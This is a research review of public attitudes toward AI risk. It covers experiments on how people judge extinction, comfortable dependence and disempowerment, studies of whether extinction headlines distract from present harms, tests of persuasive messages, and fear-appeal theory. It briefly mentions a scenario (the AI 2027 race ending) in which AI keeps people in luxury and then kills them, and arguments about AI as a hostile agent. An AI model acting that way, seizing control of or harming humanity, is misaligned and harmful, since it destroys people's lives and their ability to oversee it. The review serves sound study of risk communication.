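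This is the best causal evidence that people react badly to comfortable dependence, at least in a modest form. The service works well and nobody gets hurt, but people still object once they learn that the government couldn't go back. However, the other two drawbacks had almost the same effect (5.36 and 5.43), so participants may have been responding more to bad news about AI in general than to dependence. The question about losing control also comes close to repeating the message, so people who agree that control is slipping away have accepted the description but may not think it a disaster.

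People also seem to have become less willing to hand over decisions to AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey, from before and after the boom. In the second wave, far fewer people wanted AI to make decisions while humans stood by to intervene. The exception was hiring, where the share rose from 17.7% to 20.1%.

### Comfort without work

AI could make human workers obsolete but leave them well provided for, and people are divided about whether they would like that. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. Most said they would leave their job if they were guaranteed an income equal to their salary. A fifth of workers would stay even if the guaranteed income were as much as 120% of their salary. This attachment to work was equally common across income levels and among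 manual and office workers.

Jacobs' respondents imagined leaving a job that would still exist, in a society where other people still worked. If AI made everyone obsolete, nobody would have that choice. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research on work and happiness, suggests that choice matters a great deal. Losing a job involuntarily damages health and life satisfaction, yet unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. One explanation is that nobody expects a retired person to have a job. If so, obsolescence might hurt less if it happened to everybody. However, 67% of respondents in a poll cited in the review said that people need jobs for purpose and dignity.

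Some people reject even a very attractive version of this future. *My hobby running deranged surveys*, an informal series of US online polls with a few hundred respondents each, includes a question about a world where everyone works on whatever they like and lives well, while robots do the rest. In response, 51% thought this would be better and 25% were opposed. When the question replaced the robots with magic, support fell to 38%, so dislike of machines can't be the whole explanation. One reader of the results suggested that people may distrust any offer that sounds too good to be true.

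People's stated views on obsolescence may also differ from what they pay for. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes a market experiment in which games made entirely by AI beat games made by amateurs and professionals, even when buyers knew who had made them. Buyers were not willing to pay more when a label said that a game was human-made, or when they were told that the money would go to its maker. The human producers had enjoyed the work and expected to win. The buyers may still have preferred a world in which people design games, but one purchase does almost nothing to bring that about, so each buyer could sensibly choose the better game. The producers would then lose their work despite that preference.

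### When people think extinction is uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to measure how much worse people think extinction is than other terrible outcomes. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, and to say whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. He expected most people to choose the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was greater because killing the remaining 1% would also end humanity's future.

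Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned this into an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, and those who did then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

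Choosing the second difference means treating extinction as uniquely bad. Someone who counts only deaths will choose the first, because with eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. They still consider extinction the worst of the three outcomes.

Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the task and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They gave only the plain and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table covers only people who gave the expected ranking and shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

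| Version | British | American | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

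In the plain version, most members of the public did not find extinction uniquely bad. A larger share did when the victims were zebras or when extinction came through sterility and nobody died, though the American result for sterility was not clearly different from the plain version. Schubert and colleagues think people given the plain version were concentrating on the victims, which fits these results. A reminder about the future also raised the share, and the promise of a future without war, crime or depression raised it much further.

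Some of the change in the last two results may also have come from learning about recovery. The plain version didn't say whether humanity would recover from losing 80% of its members, while the reminder said that it could and the utopian version said that it would. A participant who read the plain version and assumed that civilisation would end either way had little reason to find the second step larger.

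A speaker who wants an audience to see extinction as uniquely bad can't rely on the word alone. The argument that a small chance of extinction outweighs a larger chance of an ordinary catastrophe depends on the future that would be lost, and most people don't consider that future unless somebody describes it. A warning that everyone will die doesn't need that description, because the deaths are frightening enough. The utopian version also suggests that a hopeful picture of the future can make extinction seem worse.

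The experiment is less informative about machine rule. Billions die in its near-extinction scenario, but nobody would die from comfortable dependence on machines, so people who judge outcomes by the deaths they cause would presumably find dependence far milder than extinction or near-extinction. Philosophers who group extinction with permanent disempowerment do so because both destroy humanity's potential, a consideration most participants neglected. The public may therefore judge the two outcomes in the phrase "extinction or severe disempowerment" very differently, though Schubert and colleagues didn't test this, and AI did not cause the catastrophes in their experiment.

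### Higher stakes and priorities

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stronger sense of the stakes would make people give extinction more priority. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of people thought extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. People considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, and most had pictured a catastrophe with great suffering. They might therefore judge extinction less harshly if they heard it described as a peaceful decline.

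When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations. People evidently accept these reasons when they see them, even if they don't think of them when comparing catastrophes.

Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical respondent in the first group put the chance of extinction at 5%, and said it would have to reach 30% before reducing it should be the highest priority.

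Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold. They asked a random half of 1,000 Americans to first consider a risk to a city of a million people, so that the far larger loss in extinction would stand out. The median threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%, but when people chose between extinction and issues such as healthcare, their priorities did not measurably change. In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by its consequences. Their priorities were almost identical to the untrained group's, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. These results suggest that people can be persuaded that extinction would be incomparably worse than other problems without giving it higher priority.

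### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns some people to read about comfortable dependence or gradual disempowerment and others to read about extinction, and compares their reactions. Wuttke and colleagues randomised a message about dependence but did not include one about extinction, while Schubert and colleagues covered extinction but no outcome in which people live under machines.

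Max Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) came closest to covering the whole range of outcomes. In it, 14,866 people answered questions, including which of his 12 futures they would prefer, from a benevolent dictator to human extinction. Respondents chose to take a survey linked to his book, and all saw the same options. Asking which future people prefer also gives little idea of how bad they find the others.

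The large experiment by Hoes and Gilardi randomised messages about extinction, but compared them with messages about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, according to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). Those harms are familiar and already happening, while permanent rule by kindly machines is as remote and speculative as extinction. Greater worry about misinformation than about extinction therefore doesn't show how people would rate rule by kindly machines. Kestin and Soares's question at Harvard doesn't show this either, because it combined extinction with disempowerment. Hou and colleagues measured worry about losing control, but they varied how human the AI sounded, not the outcome.

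Comfortable dependence on AI may get little attention because it fits none of the usual stories. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who sorted the negative stories about AI into spectacular takeovers and threats to a person's own livelihood or safety. Someone comfortably dependent on AI might never notice a takeover or a threat of that kind.

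A fair test would give all readers the same story up to the point where AI systems run the economy, and then vary only the ending. Researchers would need to ask separately how bad and how likely each ending is, and how long readers expect comfortable dependence on AI to last. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people live in luxury until the AI kills them. A reader who expects something similar may call dependence terrible because of the deaths that would follow it.

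## What extinction messages do to beliefs about AI's risks

Reading headlines about AI threatening human existence makes people think AI is somewhat more capable of causing such a catastrophe. It doesn't consistently make them less concerned about the harm AI already does, though one result points that way. Both findings come from three preregistered experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants.

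### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people in May (half of them British) and 4,800 Americans in June. Each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, along with the opening lines of the articles. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read different content in the same style. Readers can learn from so little text that some people fear extinction, but there isn't room to explain why at any length.

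The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The last column gives the p-value adjusted for the number of hypotheses in the study.

| What people judged | Experiment | Scale | Change | p-value | Corrected p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
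| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
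| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The firmest result is that people rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm. This increase was about the same size in two separate samples and remained statistically significant after the correction in both. The 0.31-point change on the ten-point scale is only about half as large, relative to the length of the scale, as the 0.25-point change on the five-point scale. It covers about 3% of the nine steps from bottom to top, compared with about 6% of the four steps on the five-point scale.

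The capability question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone who decided that AI could kill everyone, but almost certainly won't, might have given a higher answer.

Serazio's account of extinction warnings as advertising implies that people who hear them should think AI is more powerful. These readers did, but the power they saw was the power to do damage, and believing AI has that power is very different from wanting to buy it.

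In February, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. They should have fallen if the extinction headlines had distracted people from those harms. Perhaps any bad news about AI makes its other dangers look more real. That would fit the Clearer Thinking study, in which people who worried more about one danger also tended to worry more about the others.

The exception came in May, when people who had read the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter 0.42 points less if they happened. The corrected p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which doesn't prove there was no effect. Thinking about the end of humanity might well make a biased hiring program seem less significant.

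When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June, they found a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The May and June results differ by more than chance usually produces, possibly because each May participant rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, while June participants rated all of them. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, with zero still inside the plausible range. Extinction headlines may therefore make immediate harms seem slightly less serious, but a large effect is unlikely.

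Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate harms than about existential ones. Participants did think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to do so. Oddly, though, they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. They may have used the top of the scale for anything serious, or they may not have pictured everyone dying when they read the statements about catastrophe.

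### What the distraction hypothesis claims

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of extinction lowers concern about immediate harms. Its proponents are usually talking about more than public opinion.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, name wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software as the real dangers. Their main concern is regulators' attention, but they also urge the public not to fall for companies' talk of extinction. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that doomsday talk also lets a "homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation at the expense of other communities. The academic ethicists in the University of Washington's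 *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* say most directly that such predictions distract the public, and call them a disservice for that reason.

Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" implies a judgement about which risks matter. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the *Nature* editorial's closing call for "serious discussion about actual risks". Nobody would call a warning about a real and imminent catastrophe a distraction from smaller problems, so two people who disagree about the chance of extinction may also disagree about whether talking about it is a distraction, even if they agree on how much attention it takes from other subjects.

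The Zurich experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that reading about extinction makes people stop believing in, or caring about, the harm AI does now. They are less informative about attention, because a participant can rate both extinction and misinformation nine out of ten, but people have limited time to read, argue and write to politicians. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes, but their test of the distraction hypothesis relies on the ratings.

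Another limit is that the control group read nothing, so comparing against it shows only whether extinction headlines lower existing concern about immediate harms. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may also replace one about biased hiring software, and readers then miss any concern that story would have produced. Comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms is a better test of that kind of distraction.

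*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, makes a similar distinction. It counts the Zurich results as evidence against a "simple individual-level distraction hypothesis", but treats agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Most of the complaints from Hanna, Bender and the *Nature* editors were about these four issues.

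### Newspaper space, laws and funding

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the institutional version of the hypothesis as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI causes today.

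They find little support for either premise. They credit ChatGPT, not extinction warnings, with the growth in AI investment. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies used that prominence to play down risks. Companies said to steer discussion towards the future still have reason to deal with present failures, which damage their brands. For that reason, Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini system "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

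Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is fixed, since a person who starts to worry about extinction may pay more attention to how AI goes wrong now. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but seem ineffective to someone worried about extinction.

Most of their evidence shows that interest in immediate harms continued after extinction became a public topic, but it can't show how much interest there would have been otherwise. Without that publicity, Newsom might have signed more bills or fewer. The critics they answer haven't supplied that evidence either, though the critics are the ones claiming an effect. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

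Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to list the harms each article described, then sorted the resulting 47,731 entries into six categories. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content, and effects on how people think.

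A subject that ranks fifth of six probably hasn't displaced much other news coverage. But this count gives one line near the end of an article the same weight as a front-page story. Allaham and colleagues also couldn't retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, and their data stop almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction at the top of the news.

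In some places, optimism about AI may be the main thing drawing policymakers' attention away from its current harms. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the reports of all 18 US state AI committees that had published one. The committees consistently stressed AI's benefits over its risks, and their discussion of risks was often cursory and vague. The reports give good grounds for thinking that state governments neglect the harm AI does now, but enthusiasm for the technology is at least as likely a cause of that neglect as fear of extinction.

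### News articles and videos

The Zurich headlines were a few lines long and written for the experiment, whereas the Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group that asks people to list possible causes of human extinction, tested news items that the public had seen. In December 2022 it ran ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch members of Prolific. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about that danger, and then estimated the chance again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

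The observatory also asked participants to name the three most likely causes of human extinction before and after they watched a video or read an article. On average, 40% either moved AI up their list or added it, with a range of 26% to 64% across individual videos and articles. The effect was larger for videos than for articles, and larger among women than men.

Frightening pictures may explain little of video's advantage. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment within a nationally representative survey, in which some people saw menacing AIs from films and others saw virtual assistants, personal robots or no image. The images did not affect support for AI, but people who read text describing AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than people who read about it as social progress.

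The Existential Risk Observatory repeated its test in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items, and added a question that measured concern from 0 to 10. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average estimate most, by 11 points. Items from CNBC and CNN raised it by 9, and one from *The Economist* by about 8. A Fox News article and a second *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4 each.

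The observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with roughly 58% for Fox News. But the largest increase and one of the smallest both came from *Time*, so trust in the outlet can't explain the gap between them. The gap could be due to the argument, the length or the author's fame, or to chance, since only 50 people saw each item.

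Messages that raise estimates by the same amount can raise concern by different amounts. The Fox News video raised the average estimate by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did, but it raised concern by only 0.7 points, the least of the seven. *The Economist* and CNN each raised concern by 1.5 points.

A simpler way to test a message is to ask people whether it changed their minds. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, did this with 100 people in the United States, 20 of them friends and family. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 21% said much more concerned.

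This is weak evidence that public opinion on the subject is easy to influence, though Wilson calls it confirmation. He has no record of what his readers thought beforehand, and no comparison group that read about something else. Readers who have just finished an alarming text may also say it alarmed them to be polite, especially if they know the person asking.

His comparison between the texts is fairer, because he assigned them at random and any politeness from readers should affect all four. A story about gradually losing control scored highest and an explanation of how AI takes its goals literally scored lowest, but with 25 readers per text the differences could be due to chance.

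### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test of how people respond to the reasoning behind extinction warnings. Across four rounds, about 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

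Early on, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Some of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 times.

AI Impacts then dropped the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the shares raising and lowering their estimates about 6% of the time. So the arguments probably had a small effect on their own, and the counterarguments seem to have more than cancelled it. Different people took part in each round, and AI Impacts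 didn't randomise who saw the counterarguments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, a statement that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the rest, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven, and it ranked ninth at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments. AI Impacts sees this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a good argument from noise. Some participants may have skimmed the text and reacted to the threat announced in the introduction.

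The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst of all the arguments. Participants read that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". Their own estimates before reading anything averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. One reader of the results suggested that people moved towards the experts' number, which meant most of them lowered their estimates. The same number can reassure people whose guess was higher, even if it alarms those who have never considered the danger.

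The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human affairs getting out of control, such as people using AI to make catastrophic weapons or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a hostile or competing agent ranked lower. Only about 45 people read each argument, so a repeat of the test could easily produce a different ranking.

The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Those who chose among buttons, two of which covered the range below 5%, started with much lower estimates than the others. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it's hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

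### The Harvard talk

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed was a much longer exposure, at more than an hour. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They calculated these averages using the midpoint of the range each person chose.

How much people moved depended on how familiar they were with the arguments.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
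| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from only two people, too few to show that experts recognize flaws in the argument. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded to the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Experts had probably also heard Soares's case before, so the talk would have had little effect on their views.

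All the groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with the others. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second survey. People shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known very little before it, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

Confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale as the estimates rose, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement had little room to grow because it started at 93%.

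That starting point shows how unusual the audience was. People who already care about the subject chose to attend, which could bias the result in either direction. They may be more open to the message than the public and so easier to persuade, but those who already agree with it have less room to shift their opinion. Newcomers who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical of people who know little about AI either.

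The average rise may also be overstated, because 40 of the 129 people who answered before the event have no matching answers from afterward. People who were unimpressed may have been more likely to leave early or skip the second survey.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and his co-author moderated the discussion. Both had reason to hope the evening would change minds. They openly report the fall among experts and the problems with their sample, and anonymous polling left them little room to influence individual answers. But they chose the questions and the format, and a test of somebody else's talk would be more convincing.

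The result seems to conflict with the early AI Impacts round, because estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections at length. The results probably differ because Soares was there to answer him, while AI Impacts printed its objections without a reply.

### Why before-and-after tests can overstate persuasion

| Study | Design | Sample | Message | Effect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
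| Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomised experiments | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Five headlines | AI's capability to cause existential harm up 0.28 and 0.25 on a 1–5 scale, no consistent change for immediate harms | One brief exposure, and the control group read nothing |
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | Before and after | 500 Americans and Dutch | A news article or video | Average estimate up from 13.5% to 20.3% | No comparison group |
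| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Before and after | 350 Americans | One of seven news items | Average estimate up 4 to 11 points | No comparison group, 50 people per item |
| Wilson | Questions after reading only | 100 people in the US | One of four short texts | 79% said they were more concerned | Participants judged their own change |
| AI Impacts, with counterarguments | Before and after | 40 Americans | An argument and objections to it | 21 down, 7 up | Very small sample |
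| AI Impacts, main round | Before and after, with a control argument | 500 Americans | One of eleven arguments | 20% up, 15% down, average up 1.3 points | About 45 people per argument |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after | 89 people at a talk | Talk, discussion and questions | Average estimate up from 50.5% to 56.9% | Self-selected audience, no comparison group |

The percentages in the table come from different questions. The observatory asked about extinction within a century. AI Impacts included disempowerment, as did Kestin and Soares, who also told people to assume that nobody would seriously restrain the AI companies. These differences account for some of the gap between the starting points of 13.5%, 24% and 50.5%.

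Most of these tests have no comparison group, so any pressure to give the answer the researcher seems to want counts as persuasion.

Even without any pressure, someone who has just read an article about AI and extinction will probably include AI when asked to list three things that could cause extinction, because it's the most recent example they have seen. The observatory counts that as increased awareness, and in a sense it is, but the person may not consider AI any more dangerous than before.

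People's answers also vary slightly at random from one occasion to the next. These changes roughly cancel in an average, but not in a count of only the people whose estimates rose. The observatory scored participants this way, treating a higher estimate as an effect on awareness and a lower one as no effect. By that rule, the AI Impacts arguments raised awareness in 20% of the main sample, and the 15% whose estimates fell are ignored. Even the version with counterarguments would count as raising awareness in 7 of 40 people, although three times as many became less worried. The observatory's finding that the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% avoids this problem because it includes everyone's answers.

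A comparison group would show how much of a rise comes from the warning itself. Suppose some of the observatory's participants had read an article about gardening instead, and their average estimate had risen from 13.5% to 16%. The warning's own effect would then be 4.3 points instead of 6.8. Nobody knows how much such a group's estimate would really have changed. The main AI Impacts round was the only before-and-after test with anything like a control, and its average rise was 1.3 points before subtracting any change in the control.

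## Fear, hope and the belief that something can be done

People who believe that AI could kill everyone might sign a petition or decide not to think about it. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

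Some frightening messages persuade people and others fail or even backfire. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, then applied the model to environmental and technological dangers. It has four steps:

1. People judge the threat: how serious it is, and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and the message has no effect.
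2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy, which means asking whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out.
3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger. Someone worried about skin cancer who trusts sunscreen starts wearing it.
4. If the threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the danger or get angry at whoever seems to be manipulating them.

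The size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines what kind of response it is. Witte calls the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy the "critical point". Suppose a campaign makes AI seem more and more dangerous without changing what people think they can do about it. If they are sure a remedy would work, their support for it grows as the danger does. If they are only fairly confident, their support grows for a while and then collapses. If they have no confidence at all, they turn away as soon as the danger seems serious. When a message doesn't mention a remedy, people rely on what they already believe about whether anything can be done.

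Witte gives an example of a message failing at the first step. In 1988 the US government advised some 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they didn't think radon threatened them.

Nuclear accidents are more likely to cause trouble at the second step, because people dread them and don't know how to protect themselves. After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% about preventing accidents and the effects of exposure to radioactivity.

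If Witte is right, messages about different AI scenarios could fail at different steps. A warning about comfortable dependence might fail at the first step, like the advice about radon, because listeners don't see living well as a serious threat. An extinction warning is more likely to fail at the second, because the threat is obvious but one person can do very little about it.

The model fits private dangers better than political ones. Witte lists angry protest by people living near a reactor, along with denial, as a way of controlling fear. But a campaign that wants governments to ban superintelligence may be hoping for angry protest.

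### The average effect of a frightening message

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate samples, with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended position by 0.29 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), which is a fairly small effect.

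The effect varied a great deal between studies. The table shows some of the differences, in standard deviations.

| Kind of message | Average effect | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says that the response works or is easy to carry out | 0.43 | 92 |
| Doesn't say so | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses how serious the danger is and that the reader is at risk | 0.39 | 78 |
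| Stresses only how serious the danger is | 0.23 | 125 |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.24 | 13 |

Messages that included an efficacy statement were about twice as effective as those without one, as Witte's model predicts. But messages without one still had a positive effect on average, which counts against the stronger prediction that they backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably made things worse.

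Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier meta-analysis, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok in 2013, reported negative effects of fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents still argue that such appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

The average effect can also be positive when some people turn away from the message, as long as more people respond positively or their responses are stronger. Experiments are poor at detecting avoidance because participants have usually agreed to read the whole message, which they could have scrolled past at home.

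The comparison between messages with and without efficacy statements is weaker evidence than the overall effect. Researchers randomly assigned people to messages within each study, but they chose whether a study's messages would include an efficacy statement. They may be more likely to include one when the danger has an easy remedy, and the remedy could then explain part of the difference.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also checked whether very frightening messages work better than moderately frightening ones. Only 21 samples allowed the comparison, and the average difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The more frightening message could have a modest advantage or a modest disadvantage, so the result gives little support either to campaigners who favour a measured tone or to those who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, want to say outright that everyone will die.

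Much less research measures what people do afterwards. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

### Do reminders of death make people stop listening?

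Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings have a special problem because people defend themselves against reminders of their own death. They expect most of the public to notice a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it is bold, and then to dismiss it. They suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it.

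Their argument relies on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. Two of its founders, Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg, explain it with colleagues in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues, 2021). The theory holds that people's knowledge that they will die could terrify them, and that they keep this terror in check through their self-esteem, their close relationships and their worldview (the shared beliefs that make life seem meaningful).

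Terror management theory describes two kinds of defence against thoughts of death. While people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away, deny that they are at risk, or take precautions that make death seem further off. Once they have stopped thinking about death but the thought could still easily return, they defend their worldview and self-esteem more strongly, even where these have nothing to do with the danger.

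According to the theory, people may respond to a warning by dismissing it or by taking precautions, since both are defences. Pyszczynski and colleagues found both reactions in the Covid-19 pandemic. Some people called the virus no worse than seasonal flu, but surveys suggested that 92% followed the guidelines for avoiding infection to at least some extent. To predict which reaction a warning will produce, a campaigner needs something more, such as Witte's account of efficacy.

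The second kind of defence could still be a problem for campaigners. If a warning makes people cling to what they already believe, someone who trusts technology to solve problems might trust it even more after hearing that it could kill everyone. The evidence for this defence comes from experiments in which people write about their own death and then judge someone who supports or attacks their worldview. In a well-known 1994 study, thinking about dying strengthened Americans' preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one.

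*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat that study in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with advice from several of the original researchers, and the others designed their own from the published description. Neither group found the effect. The published version of the paper reports results from 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants after exclusions.

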